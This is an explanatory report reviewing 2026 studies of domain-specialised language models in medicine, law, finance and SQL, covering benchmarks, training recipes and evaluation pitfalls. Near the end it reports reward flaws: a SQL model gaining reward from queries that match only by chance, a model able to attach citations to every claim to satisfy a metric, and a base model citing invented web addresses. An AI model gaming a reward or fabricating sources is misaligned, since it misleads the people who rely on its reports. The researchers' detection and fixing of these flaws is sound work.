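The broadest comparison is *Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026), which tested 61 models on public medical benchmarks, some of them at several settings, for a total of 71 configurations. A program can check the answers on 19 of the 30 benchmarks, which cover tasks such as exam questions and clinical calculations. The other 11 are open-ended, with tasks such as replying to a patient or writing a clinical note, and other models grade the answers.

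An average of raw scores from such different tests would mean little, so the team used a win rate. On each benchmark, a model earns one point for every rival it beats, half a point for a tie and nothing for a loss. Its win rate there, W, is the average of these points. The overall figure weights each benchmark by the logarithm of its number of questions, N:

win rate = Σ log(N) × W / Σ log(N).

A benchmark with 10,000 questions therefore counts only twice as much as one with 100. The win rate records only which model scored higher, so a one-question lead counts as much as a lead of five hundred. On the benchmarks that can be checked, the medical models compared with their base models as follows.

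| Medical model | Base or nearest general model | General model's win rate | Medical model's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma 4B | Gemma 3 4B | 0.321 | 0.378 |
| MedGemma 27B | Gemma 3 27B | 0.461 | 0.502 |
| AntAngelMed 100B | Ling Flash 2.0 | 0.517 | 0.552 |
| Baichuan M2 32B | Qwen2.5 32B | 0.500 | 0.552 |
| Baichuan M3 235B | Qwen3 235B Thinking | 0.603 | 0.598 |

In a pool of 71 configurations, a rise of 0.04 in average win rate means overtaking about three more rivals on a typical benchmark. The gains were spread over most of the benchmarks, so they look real. They are about as large as the gain from one step up in model size, or a little smaller. The average win rate was 0.373 for models with fewer than 7 billion weights, 0.455 for 7–19 billion, 0.502 for 20–40 billion, 0.546 for larger open-weight models and 0.645 for commercial ones. Google's medical training of Gemma 3 27B,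 which produced MedGemma 27B, closed a little over a fifth of the gap in win rate between the base model and the average commercial model.

Some of the gain may come from longer thinking. Warner and colleagues ran OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models at several levels of reasoning effort. Going from low to high raised the 20-billion-weight model's score from 0.482 to 0.536 and the 120-billion-weight model's from 0.552 to 0.587, without any further training. Four of the five medical models also used far more computing time than the general models beside them in the table. MedGemma 27B needed 40 processor-hours for the checkable benchmarks, compared with 6 for Gemma 3 27B, and AntAngelMed needed 69, compared with 17 for Ling Flash. The exception was Baichuan M3, which needed 241, compared with 403 for Qwen3 235B. These times are rough, because the team did not tune its software for every model,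 but they suggest that the other four medical models write much longer answers than the general models do. Training a model to reason at length about medical questions is a legitimate way to improve it, but it is different from teaching it more medicine.

Baichuan M2, from a Chinese company, reasons before it answers and Qwen2.5 does not, so its gain over Qwen2.5 combines the effects of medical and reasoning training. On the checkable benchmarks, M2 scored slightly below Qwen3 30B, a newer general model of similar size (0.552 to 0.559), and Baichuan M3 scored slightly below the general model it was built on. On the open-ended benchmarks, both beat the Qwen3 models, M2 by 0.476 to 0.413 and M3 by 0.568 to 0.516. Baichuan's training seems to have improved how the models answer health questions more than what they know, though the graders may simply have liked the style.

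### One recipe on six base models

Most developers of medical models keep their training data private, so it is hard to say why one model gained more than another. In *MeditronFO*, Theimer-Lienhard, El Guedj and colleagues (2026) published their training data and applied the same training recipe to six base models.

The training set has about 534,000 questions with answers. About 196,000 come from seven public medical question sets. The open-weight model gpt-oss-120b wrote the rest: 185,000 that imitate the public sets, 130,000 based on 14,192 clinical guidelines, and 24,000 short patient cases modelled on tricky cases written by clinicians. Four clinicians helped write the prompts. For instance, they narrowed an instruction about avoiding "outdated" treatments because it could backfire in hospitals with few resources.

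The same model then wrote all the answers. It had eight attempts at each question with a known right answer, and the team dropped the question if none of them matched, which removed about 8% of the multiple-choice questions. This filter keeps out faulty reasoning, but it also discards questions the teacher model cannot answer, so the student models had little chance to learn anything beyond what the teacher could supply. Errors remained. A clinician rejected 10 of 60 items from an early version. After repairs, two other models checked samples of the final set and flagged 10–12% of the items. The true error rate is probably higher, since these checkers had found only half of the factual errors in the clinician's 60 items.

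Each base model then went through ordinary instruction fine-tuning, for one or two passes over the data. The largest, Apertus 70B, took about three hours on 64 graphics processors. The team measured the result in three main ways:

- The exam score is the average of four multiple-choice tests. MedQA comes from American licensing exams, MedMCQA from Indian entrance exams and PubMedQA from research abstracts. MedXpertQA has hard specialist questions with about ten options each.
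- HealthBench has 5,000 health conversations, each with a checklist that physicians wrote. Another model, here Google's Gemma 4 31B, decides which items on the checklist an answer meets.
- IFEval tests instruction following with 541 requests whose instructions a program can check, such as a word limit.

The table shows the change in points after medical training. It also includes MedGemma 27B, which Google trained from the same Gemma model using its own undisclosed method.

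| Base model | Exams | Exams, lenient reading | HealthBench | HealthBench, corrected for length | Instruction following |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 70B | +5.3 | +4.9 | +10.0 | +4.6 | −20.5 |
| OLMo 2 32B | +4.9 | +1.7 | +15.0 | +9.1 | +2.6 |
| Apertus 8B | +3.3 | +3.2 | +16.1 | +6.1 | −31.4 |
| EuroLLM 22B | +0.2 | +0.1 | +3.5 | −3.3 | −5.5 |
| EuroLLM 9B | −0.2 | +1.7 | +15.3 | +8.0 | −17.6 |
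| Gemma 3 27B | +0.6 | +0.6 | +0.8 | −1.4 | −20.0 |
| Gemma 3 27B, trained by Google | +7.3 | not given | −0.6 | +0.8 | −1.3 |

Three of the six models gained three to five points on the exams, and the changes in the other three were too small to distinguish from chance. Even the clear gains should be discounted somewhat, because the standard grading program marks a reply wrong unless it finds an option letter after the word "Answer". The program could not read 6.4% of OLMo 2's replies before training. With a more forgiving program, OLMo 2's gain shrank from 4.9 points to 1.7, so about two thirds of its improvement came from formatting its answers more readably.

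Training on questions from the same exams explains much of the remaining gain. Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues retrained both Apertus models, leaving out one part of the data at a time, and only removing the public question sets clearly lowered scores. Those sets include the training portions of MedQA, MedMCQA and PubMedQA, three of the four exams in the test. Leaving out the 130,000 guideline questions, which one would expect to add the most medical knowledge, made no clear difference. Practice does not explain all of the gain, because Apertus 70B also rose from 13.0% to 17.3% on MedXpertQA, which supplied no training questions. However, random guessing would score about 10% on that exam, since each question has ten options.

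The choice of base model mattered more than the medical training. Medical training raised Apertus 70B's average score on the four exams and HealthBench from 48.4% to 54.6%, but Gemma 3 27B, less than half the size, scored 58.0% without any. A hospital that needs a model with fully public training data may still prefer Apertus, since Google does not publish Gemma's, but one that only wants good answers would do better to start from Gemma. Gemma still had room to improve, since Google's own training added 7.3 points on the exams, though nobody outside Google can say which part of that training made the difference. The training by Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues changed Gemma little, and one reason may be that they used a learning rate five to ten times lower than for the other models.

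The gains on HealthBench are smaller after adjusting for answer length. Apertus 70B rose from 39.4% to 49.3% with medical training, but its average answer also grew from 3,250 to 5,061 characters, and longer answers have more chances to meet a checklist item. A correction from OpenAI, which created HealthBench, subtracts 1.47 points for every 500 characters above 2,000 and adds the same amount for every 500 below. This lowers the base model's score by 3.7 points to 35.7% and the medical model's by 9.0 points to 40.3%, leaving about half of the gain. After the correction, two models, EuroLLM 22B and Gemma, score lower with medical training than without it.

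The correction for length may be too harsh, since longer answers can contain more useful content. In the four models that improved most, accuracy rose by four to seven points, and the models became much better at telling people to seek emergency care. But completeness rose by 19 to 32 points, while communication quality fell in four of the six models.

Instruction following declined most. Apertus 8B followed 70.1% of the checkable instructions before training and 38.6% afterwards. The teacher's style caused part of this loss. When Qwen3.8 27B wrote the training answers instead, both Apertus models scored about 50%, which recovered roughly a third of the loss. MedGemma lost only 1.3 points, so medical training need not cause a loss this large. Instruction following matters in a clinic because someone has to correct the output when a model ignores a request to list only drug interactions or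 to keep a discharge note under 200 words.

### What else moves a medical score

Small details of a multiple-choice test can shift a score by as much as medical training does. Warner and colleagues found that smaller models and medical models were the most likely to choose the right option but ignore formatting instructions, so a strict scoring program can understate their ability. On M-ARC, a set of 100 unusual questions, Grok 4's score varied by 11 points when the team shuffled the options and by 2 points when they repeated the test in the same order. Adding a fifth, wrong option to four-option questions also lowered scores, most of all for small models, which suggests that many of their correct answers were uncertain.

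Open-ended tests have no answer options, so a grader has to score the responses. On HealthBench, OpenAI reported 53.0% for gpt-oss-120b at its lowest reasoning effort, with GPT-4.1 as the grader. Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues ran the same model at the same effort, and its answers scored 59.9% when graded by Gemma 4 31B and 69.3% when the same answers were graded by Qwen3 30B. The 16-point gap between the lowest and highest scores is as large as the biggest raw gain from medical training in the table above. A comparison between two models is reliable only if the same grader marked both, and even then the grader may be biased.

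Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues graded answers by preference, with three models judging by vote which of two answers was better for each of 516 difficult cases from clinicians. The judges saw each pair in both orders, and a verdict that changed with the order counted as a tie. Apertus 70B with medical training beat its base model 89.7% of the time. On pairs where the clinicians all agreed, the judges' agreement with them had a Cohen's kappa of 0.56, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. On safety, one judge's kappa with the clinicians was only 0.31, but the clinicians' kappa with each other was also 0.31, so no grader could have done much better.

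The two medical versions of Gemma 3 27B are the clearest example of how much the choice of measure matters. Google's MedGemma leads by 6.7 points on the exams. The EPFL version leads by 1.4 points on HealthBench but trails by 2.2 after the correction for length. It also wins 57% of the votes when the two are compared directly.

### A medical model that knows medical words no better

Medical fine-tuning should readily improve a model's grasp of specialist vocabulary. Keng and Sun (2026), in *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models*, compared two versions of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights: Meta's general model and UltraMedical, fine-tuned on medical data. In one test, each model read a line from a patient's record and chose the right definition of a term from five. In the other, it decided whether a term was jargon that a layperson would not understand.

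| Test | General Llama | UltraMedical | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the definition (1,495 questions) | 76.1% | 74.1% | 20% |
| Spotting jargon (2,990 questions) | 58.8% | 53.1% | 50% |

The two-point difference on definitions is within the margin of error, but UltraMedical was clearly worse than the general model at spotting jargon. It got 368 terms wrong that the general model got right, and in 367 of those cases it called an ordinary word, such as "elevated" or "vaccination", jargon. It was also overconfident on both tests, meaning that its answers were right less often than the probabilities it gave them implied.

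To find out what had changed inside the model, Keng and Sun split its output into the contributions of 1,056 components. These are attention heads, the units that carry out attention, and the processing blocks that follow them in each layer. The score for each possible answer is a sum,

score = Σ w × (U · C),

where C is one component's output, U converts that output into support for each answer, and w is a weight, normally 1. By scoring every component on its own, they could rank the components by how well each performed the task. The two models had largely the same components at the top, in similar order. On the definitions test, removing the best 20 reduced both models to guessing. So medical training had not moved the knowledge of jargon to a new place or built a new store of it. It had turned up the volume on a few components that were already there and that favoured the answer "jargon".

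The researchers then adjusted only the weights w in each model to suit jargon spotting. For UltraMedical, this almost switched off two components and raised accuracy from 53.1% to 56.1%. The model no longer classed words such as "tablet" and "addiction" as jargon. The same procedure lowered the general model's score by one point because that model had no such bias to correct.

This account is plausible but explains only part of how the model works, because the method measures what each component adds directly to the answer but not its effect on later components. It is also based on a single pair of models, and Keng and Sun do not claim to have isolated the effect of medical training.

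The jargon test has a weakness in its labels. All its terms came from patient records, where medical experts had marked them as hard for people with a seventh-grade education. Keng and Sun moved a term to the "not jargon" group if its medical definition was close to an everyday dictionary definition. UltraMedical therefore lost a point for labelling "vaccination" as jargon, even though the experts had originally marked the word as hard. Both models scored barely above guessing, which also suggests that the labels are noisy. The definitions test does not have this problem, and it supports the more modest conclusion that medical fine-tuning brought no gain in understanding medical terms.

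### From the exam to the clinic

An exam question includes a tidy summary, the decision to make and a list of options, but a doctor has to work out which findings matter and what the question is. In *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured how much of their performance models keep without this help. They wrote 1,536 items in Chinese at three levels and tested ten recent models. A model's score is the share of checklist points it earns, and any answer with a dangerous error gets no points.

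| Level | What the model receives | Range of scores |
|---|---|---|
| Guideline knowledge | A multiple-choice question about a guideline | 0.975–0.997 |
| Standard cases | A stated clinical question and the facts needed to answer it | 0.292–0.658 |
| Real laboratory reports | A complete report, with no question stated | 0.182–0.447 |

At the top level, the ten models' scores differed by at most seven questions out of 319, so a test of this kind can no longer show whether medical training helps. On the laboratory reports, the models earned 77% of the points for picking out the relevant results but only 16% for recommending what to do next, which takes the kind of judgement that the underwriter has.

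The low scores partly reflect the marking. Some points required the answer to name the guideline behind a conclusion, which the prompt had not asked for, so a sound answer could lose them. Longer answers scored higher here too, by about 0.06 per 1,000 extra characters. Zhao and colleagues did not test doctors, so we don't know what a good human score would be.

The two medical systems tested, Baichuan M4 and OpenEvidence, ranked first and second overall, scoring 0.563 and 0.449. This is encouraging for specialisation, but a general model, Kimi K3, scored 0.446, and OpenEvidence ranked only seventh on the standard cases. The researchers used OpenEvidence through its website and most of the others through a programming interface. They draw no conclusion about medical systems as a class, and the comparison included no base models, so it cannot show what medical training contributed.

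Studies that compare medical models with their base models give mixed results on non-exam questions. In *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2026), several medical models that beat their base models on MedQA scored below them on questions closer to clinical work. In *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026), MedGemma was about as accurate as Gemma models of the same size at answering questions on patient records. This is unsurprising, because the model only has to find the answer in the record.

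*MEDSYN* (2026) tests whether models that can read both images and text reach the right diagnosis in complex cases. In cardiology and respiratory medicine, medical models averaged 64.1%, against 46.2% for general open models with ten times as many weights and 60.0% for commercial models. The medical models had this advantage in only these two of the eight specialties. The paper suggests that fine-tuning teaches a model to connect the shape of a heart tracing with events in the heart. If so, medical training helps most when the evidence is a kind of data that general training includes little of.

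Real patients leave out details, mention them late or describe them oddly, which adds difficulties that written cases don't contain. Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues cite CRAFT-MD, an evaluation in which models that did very well on exam-style cases did significantly worse on the same cases in conversation with a patient.

A better test is to put a model in a clinic, as Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026) did in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*. At a primary care practice in Boston, 100 patients described their problem to Google's AMIE in a text chat, up to five days before an urgent appointment, while a physician watched for danger. The physicians never had to stop a chat. In 90% of cases, AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the final diagnosis recorded in the patient's chart eight weeks later. Reviewers who did not know the source rated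 AMIE's diagnoses and treatment plans about as highly as the clinicians', although the clinicians' plans were more practical and cost-effective.

The version of AMIE in this study was Gemini 2.5 Pro with no medical fine-tuning. Its developers adapted it through prompts, a fixed sequence of conversation stages, and feedback from clinicians. The study is therefore evidence of what a strong general model can do with careful instructions.

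It is harder to establish whether such help improves patients' health. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports a randomised trial in 16 Kenyan clinics with 9,691 patients. Of the clinical officers who treated them, 52 had a language model's help inside the medical record and 51 did not. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the assisted group and 2.0% in the other. After statistical adjustment, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the model's help, but the range of uncertainty ran from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the trial did not show a benefit. It found no sign of harm. With so few failures, the trial could have detected only a large effect. It also could not measure the value of a model's medical training, which would require comparing clinicians who use a medical model with clinicians who use the base model it was built from.

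## What have companies gained by training on their own data?

General models have already trained on published medical literature, which limits what further medical training can add. A company's private records are a better test because no general model has trained on them. In 2026, two firms published detailed accounts of training open-weight models on such data. Thomson Reuters, which owns the legal database Westlaw and the news agency Reuters, used its archive, and the hedge fund Bridgewater used its investors' decisions about what is worth reading.

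### How Thomson Reuters trained its model

Thomson Reuters launched its model, Thomson, in August 2026. It started from Qwen3.5-397B, an open-weight Chinese model with 397 billion weights that had already gone through instruction tuning and reinforcement learning. Chen, Parker and colleagues describe the stages that followed in *Thomson*.

| Stage | Training material | Running time |
|---|---|---|
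| Changing the model's values | Better and worse answers on contested political subjects | 4 hours |
| Continued pretraining | 200 billion tokens, a third of them the company's own documents | 12 days |
| Merging | None (the team averaged the new weights with the earlier ones) | Negligible |
| Preference training | Pairs of a better and a worse answer | 16 hours |
| Reinforcement learning | Legal, research and general tasks with scoring rules | 8 days |

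The first stage produced an intermediate model called Snowdon, which matters here mainly because the team measures some of Thomson's gains from it.

For continued pretraining, the data company DatologyAI selected 200 billion tokens from more than 19 trillion, or about 1%. It removed duplicates, low-quality pages and any document that shared a run of 13 words with a test, and it favoured documents that resembled the work lawyers would give the model. The resulting data was split about equally between Thomson Reuters documents, rewritten versions of those documents, and general replay data. *How we built Thomson* (Kardos-Nyheim, 2026) reports that less than 10% of Thomson Reuters' content has been used so far. Thomson Reuters bought Kardos-Nyheim's start-up in 2024, and its team built the model.

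One court opinion about transferring prisoners between states, full of page numbers and strings of citations, was rewritten as a short case study. The case study opens with the legal questions, names only the key cases in its analysis, and includes review questions with answers. As in other work on synthetic rewriting, it restates the same facts in a form that is easier to learn. It also resembles the question-and-answer text the model was last trained on, so training on it should disrupt the finished model less than training on raw opinions would.

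Even so, continued pretraining damaged the abilities that Qwen had gained in its later training stages. The team's main repair was model merging, which averages each weight before and after the new training:

merged weight = (1 − α) × weight before + α × weight after.

With α at 0.3, a weight that moved from 0.20 to 0.30 ends at 0.23.

To find the best combination, Chen and colleagues trained at four learning rates and four lengths, from 20 to 200 billion tokens. They defined the strength of a run as its learning rate multiplied by its length, so the strongest run was 100 times as strong as the weakest. They merged each result with the earlier weights in proportions from 1:9 up to the new weights alone, and gave every model the same amount of later training. Strong training followed by a merge that kept less of the new weights did best on both legal and general tests. Gentler methods (LoRA,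 a lower learning rate or a shorter run) protected general ability but lost about as much in legal skill, and after the later stages none beat a model that had skipped continued pretraining.

This is the project's best evidence that the new text helped, because the comparison model went through the same later stages without that text. However, the team reports the comparison in standardised scores, not in benchmark points.

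### Instruction fine-tuning by another route

The team left out a separate stage of instruction fine-tuning, which may seem odd in a project about specialisation. Their experiments had shown that it quickly eroded general ability, even with a broad mixture of examples that included replay data. They used direct preference optimisation (DPO) instead, which trains a model to favour the better of two answers. Their version minimises

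loss = −log σ(β × [h(better) − h(worse)]) + α × (next-token loss on the better answer).

Here h is the logarithm of the ratio between the model's probability for a token and a frozen reference copy's, averaged over the answer's tokens. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly the training pushes the model. The first term falls as the better answer becomes more likely relative to the worse one. The second term is ordinary instruction fine-tuning, weighted by a new α unrelated to the merge. The team set α high for tasks with one strict answer or format and near zero for matters of style. Continued pretraining had also included a good deal of question-and-answer text from the rewritten documents. Thomson therefore learned from requests and good answers, but never from those alone.

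The company's archive supplied many of the preference pairs. A model read a document, checked that it had enough substance, and wrote a question that the document answered. The question included every fact needed to work out the answer. Several models then attempted it without the document, and a judge with the document picked a better and a worse answer. For some questions, a critic with the document gave an answering model one hint at a time as it reasoned. That model never saw the document, so it practised reaching the expert's conclusion rather than copying it.

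Other pairs corrected the base model's habit of answering without searching. When given a news research task and a set of search tools, it did this on its first step 81.4% of the time, and a typical such answer cited seven invented web addresses. After the first round of preference training, the rate had fallen to 14.0%. A second round added pairs in which the better answer was to search.

The last training stage was reinforcement learning on whole research assignments, in which the model used the company's own search tools. Programs checked that cited cases existed, and judge models checked that the cases supported the claims. In the smaller version of Thomson, built on Qwen3.6-35B, the share of claims directly supported by their citations rose from 47% to 65% during the first part of this stage, and the share with no citation fell from 13% to about 1%. The second change is easier to learn,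 since a model can achieve it by attaching a citation to every claim.

### What Thomson gained

Chen and colleagues compared Thomson with its base model and with general models, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, on 24 test categories. All figures are percentages.

| Test | Base model | Thomson | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 24 categories | 73.0 | 78.5 | 79.5 |
| Legal average (10 categories) | 73.3 | 78.4 | 78.3 |
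| Tax average (2) | 81.9 | 85.1 | 86.3 |
| General average (9) | 73.5 | 76.7 | 78.7 |
| Coding | 43.9 | 39.9 | 57.4 |
| Factuality | 76.2 | 73.7 | 71.4 |
| Long documents | 53.0 | 75.3 | 75.2 |
| Political neutrality | 51.5 | 97.3 | 82.8 |

Thomson beat its base model in all ten legal categories. Its score rose from 70.6 to 85.7 on the Harvey Legal Agent Benchmark, a set of long legal assignments, and from 40.9 to 56.3 on ContractScrub, which tests the final review of a contract. Exam scores changed much less, rising four points on the American bar exam and falling half a point on a set of law-school questions. As in medicine, training seems to have improved performance on professional work more than the knowledge that exams test.

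The overall gain of 5.5 points is less solid. More than half of it comes from the last two rows of the table, political neutrality and long documents, and the average gain across the other 22 categories is about 2.9 points. Political neutrality was a deliberate target. The jump on long documents is harder to credit to the specialised training, because Snowdon already scored 74.6 after a few hours of training on political values, which could hardly have taught it to read long documents. The base model's 53.0 probably reflects a problem in the test run. Without the long-document row, Thomson's general average is only about one point above the base model's, which is still a good result for a model trained so heavily on one field.

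Coding did get worse, and the team acknowledges mild forgetting there. The fall in factuality is more relevant to a legal product. The factuality score combines a test of obscure facts with tests of whether a model recognizes when the documents it receives contradict each other or lack the answer. Thomson and its base were level on obscure facts (54.4 and 54.1) and on contradictions, so the loss probably comes from questions that the documents cannot answer.

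The smaller Thomson gained less, rising from 71.7 to 74.6 overall and from 72.7 to 75.2 on law. GLM-5.2, a newer Chinese open-weight model without any of this training, scored 78.1 on the legal tests, close to the large Thomson's score.

The team also tried improving the base model without training it, by having it write three answers to each question and then combine them into a fourth. This raised its average on four test families from 65.1 to 71.2, while Thomson scored 71.9 with a single answer. The method closed about nine tenths of the gap at roughly four times the running cost. For a company that answers millions of questions, training is the cheaper way to get the same improvement, but a firm with a few hundred a day might reasonably choose to combine answers instead.

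Thomson's final training run took about three weeks and cost under $450,000 by the team's estimate, or about 1% of the programme's total cost of about $40 million. That total includes staff, experts, outside partners and experiments, and much of it went towards methods the company can use again. A firm without the cleaned archive, the scoring rules and the several dozen engineers would have to pay for those first.

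### A better model or a better library?

Weeks before the launch, Thomson Reuters (2026) published a test on 53 legal research questions written by its own specialists. Thomson could search Westlaw and Practical Law, the company's collection of practice guides, while its rivals searched the open web. Thomson scored 0.83 on factuality, defined here as the share of claims that the cited sources support, while two leading general models scored 0.65 and 0.68.

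Robert Ambrogi, a lawyer and journalist who writes LawNext, objected that the test compared the libraries more than the models. He argued that any capable model with access to Westlaw should beat one that has only the web, and that the test could not show how the rivals would perform with the same access. Joel Hron, the company's chief technology officer, replied that it had also run that comparison. When all four models had access to Thomson Reuters content, overall scores ranged from 0.81 to 0.91, and Thomson scored 0.89.

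Chen and colleagues' later figures largely support Ambrogi. Every model in this table worked on the same questions with the same search tools.

| Model, with the same tools | Factuality | Completeness | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model (Qwen3.5-397B) | 0.85 | 0.82 | 87.3 |
| Thomson | 0.83 | 0.87 | 88.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 90.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.76 | 0.85 | 85.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.82 | 0.69 | 80.6 |

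With access to the library, the base model was slightly more factual than Thomson, so the company's training cannot explain the lead of 0.15 or more over the web-connected models. The training did make the reports more complete, and it raised the overall score by 1.6 points on legal research and 3.7 points on tax research. Thomson Reuters is right that its training produces gains that access to content alone does not, but on legal research the gain is small. The team stresses the rise in factuality from 0.71 to 0.83, but that rise is measured from Snowdon, and most of it recovered factuality lost in the first stage.

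LawNext's *Thomson Reuters Launches Thomson, Its Own Proprietary LLM* (2026) reports another comparison, which the company presented at the launch briefing. Thomson was "certainly not the leader yet" with web access alone, but it outscored two rivals in the test that used Thomson Reuters content. It had been trained with the tools used in that test during reinforcement learning, so some advantage there is to be expected.

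In a blind trial, 35 attorney editors wrote 3,035 requests from their daily work and compared two answers to each. On legal requests, they preferred Thomson, with its legal and news databases, in 54–64% of comparisons with web-connected models from OpenAI and Anthropic. They rated the answers about equally sound in law but found Thomson's more complete and useful. They also compared the full system with Thomson alone, without search tools or detailed instructions. On legal requests, they preferred the full system 41% of the time and the model alone 40%.

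This could mean that Thomson has enough parametric knowledge to handle everyday legal questions unaided, or that the lawyers judged answers mostly by reading them and seldom checked the sources. The trial did not include the unmodified Qwen for comparison, so its results cannot show which explanation is right or whether the knowledge came from the new training.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from the company. An outside tester, Vals AI, ran Thomson on three benchmarks in legal research, tax and finance. Two law professors also tried the model before launch, according to The Next Web's *Thomson Reuters built its own model on a Chinese open base*. One put questions from his corporate tax class to Thomson, ChatGPT and Claude. All three answered correctly, but he said he preferred Thomson's answers for their links to treatises. The company has since released the weights of the smaller model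 for academic and non-commercial use, so researchers can at least compare that version with its base.

### What investors want to read

Bridgewater's project was much narrower. *Learning to Replicate Expert Judgment in Financial Tasks* (Su, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt to automate the first sorting of the documents that reach an investor each day. Bridgewater worked on six tasks with Thinking Machines Lab, whose Tinker service lets customers fine-tune open-weight models without running their own hardware.

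| Task | What the model decides |
|---|---|
| Financial articles | Whether an article matters to a senior investment professional |
| Central bank documents | Whether a document signals where interest rates are heading |
| Research documents | Whether a document helps answer an investor's question |
| Recurring reports | Whether a report is all boilerplate or includes new analysis, and where the new analysis ends |
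| Long documents | Where the boilerplate begins |
| Emails | Where the boilerplate begins |

Investors make these decisions easily but struggle to explain them. For example, they marked an article on President Trump's claim to Greenland as irrelevant to American markets and one on his threat of new tariffs on China as highly relevant. Both articles concern politics and trade, so a simple rule about subject matter would not separate them.

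Five general models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google scored between 45.6% and 50.1% when the prompt only stated each task. Bridgewater's experts then wrote detailed instructions and changed some of the questions. For news, they replaced "relevant or not" with three labels, because a small company's share sale is financially relevant but doesn't interest an investor who follows whole economies. Scores rose to between 74.3% and 78.2%, and GPT-5.5 scored highest. Automatic methods for improving the prompts did not raise scores any higher. The investors wanted at least 80% before they would rely on such a system.

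To go further, the team needed examples of the investors' decisions. Bridgewater first bought labels from non-expert contractors, but models trained on those labels did poorly because many were wrong. Having investors check every document would have been expensive, so the team trained a model on the contractors' labels and ran it on the same documents. The investors then checked only the documents where the model's answer differed from the contractors' label, because a mismatch meant that either the case was hard or the label was wrong.

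The scheme saves experts a lot of time, but it would miss a mistake that the contractors made consistently. The model would learn the mistake and its output would match theirs, so no expert would see the document. The final test used separate documents.

The team then trained Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model, by reinforcement learning. A standard method brought a large improvement but left accuracy below 80%. Three changes closed the rest of the distance:

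- **Batches from one task at a time.** Training took a batch from each task in turn, instead of mixing all six in every batch. This improved accuracy by 12.1%.
- **Limits on the correction for old attempts.** The attempts used in training come from a slightly older copy of the model, so the trainer multiplies each token's signal by the ratio of its new probability to its old one. A method called CISPO caps this ratio, here with different limits in the two directions, and it improved accuracy by 10.1%.
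- **A teacher that improves.** The reward fell when the model drifted too far from a teacher, which was an earlier copy of itself. Every 20 steps the current model became the teacher if it had set a new record on validation documents. This beat a teacher that stayed fixed by 3.1%.

These gains cannot be added together, because the team measured each one by changing a single part of the recipe. The third technique resembles the self-distillation that Kaplan and colleagues used to preserve old facts, but here it mainly made learning a new task more stable.

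The finished model scored 84.7%, 6.5 points above GPT-5.5, the best general model in the comparison. It made about 30% fewer mistakes and cost 13.8 times less per task. This clear lead at a much lower cost makes the result stronger than Thomson's. Most of the improvement still came from the expert prompts, which raised GPT-5.5's score by nearly 30 points. This suggests that the investors could put much of their judgement into words when asked, and that training supplied the part they could not.

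Bridgewater's figures come from its own tests, and The Decoder's *GPT and Claude failed Bridgewater's finance tests* points out that both companies have an interest in the outcome. Accuracy here means agreement with Bridgewater's investors. Su and colleagues do not report how often two investors agree with each other, so it is hard to judge how much room for improvement is left. The general models in the comparison date from May or earlier, and by August Bridgewater was testing newer ones on a different task.

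### Correcting the answer key

That task was writing queries in SQL, the language used to search the databases where companies keep much of their data. A useful assistant would turn a question such as "Which customers spent most last quarter?" into a correct query. In *Putting Task Expertise into RL*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained a model to do this with public data, whereas the investors used private labels.

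The researchers audited 2,500 examples from the training set of BIRD, a widely used public benchmark, and found errors in more than half of the queries that serve as correct answers. A language model used as an auditor was usually right when it flagged an error, but it caught only 24.5% of the errors that human experts found. The team therefore had experts correct the examples and had a second expert check the first one's work.

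To isolate the effect of the corrections, they trained Qwen3-235B once on the original examples and once on the corrected ones. The corrected data improved accuracy by 16% on a cleaned version of BIRD's test and by 12% and 14% on two harder benchmarks the team had not edited. Muennighoff and colleagues had made good use of worked solutions even though only about half were correct, but they were teaching a style of reasoning by example. In reinforcement learning, the answer key determines which attempts the training reinforces, so a wrong key trains the model towards the wrong answer.

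The usual reward also had a flaw that correct labels could not fix. The model gets this reward when its query returns the same result as the correct query on one database, which a wrong query can do by chance. In one example, the model averaged the prices of individual items when the question asked for the average order total. The results matched only because every order in that database contained a single item. A program that tests whether two queries would return the same results on other databases showed that 32.8% of the positive rewards in a pilot run had gone to queries that were not equivalent to the correct ones. The team reduced the reward in such cases.

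They also made the model turn each piece of background information in the prompt into an explicit condition and check its query against those conditions. Otherwise it tended to fall back on what it had learned in pretraining. For instance, when told that "sodium-free" meant zero sodium, it used a threshold of under five.

Zhu and colleagues applied all of this to Kimi-K2.6, another open-weight model. Corrected data alone brought it to 88.55% on the cleaned test, and adding the new rewards raised it to 91.37%, at 3.5 cents per task. When the model wrote 16 queries and chose one from the largest group with matching results, it reached 92.97%, at 56 cents per task. The team compares this with a human score of 92.96% and reports that the model was more accurate than Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra at 12–15% of their cost.

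The comparison with human performance is weak evidence. The human score comes from BIRD, while the model was scored on a test set that the team had corrected after finding errors in over half of it, so the two scores may not be based on the same answers. They also differ by only 0.01 points. The comparison with the original training data is much stronger evidence, and the team has published its code and data for others to check.

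### Content, skill and judgement

The two companies taught their models different things. Thomson Reuters taught its model content from its archive and legal skills such as searching a database, drafting, and citing a case that supports the point. Much of that skill is not private, which may be why GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.8 do about as well on the legal tests without the archive. Bridgewater added little content, since the document was already in the prompt. It taught its model the investors' sense of what mattered, which the general models lacked and could not have learned from reading because the investors had never written it down.

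Insurance underwriting looks more like Bridgewater's problem. An underwriter who cannot state her rule can still mark applications as acceptable or not, and several thousand of these labels could train a model much as the investors' labels did. The results with expert prompts suggest that she should first try to write down as much of her rule as she can, which is cheaper and may bring most of the improvement. Whether training is worth its cost then depends on how much more it improves the model.

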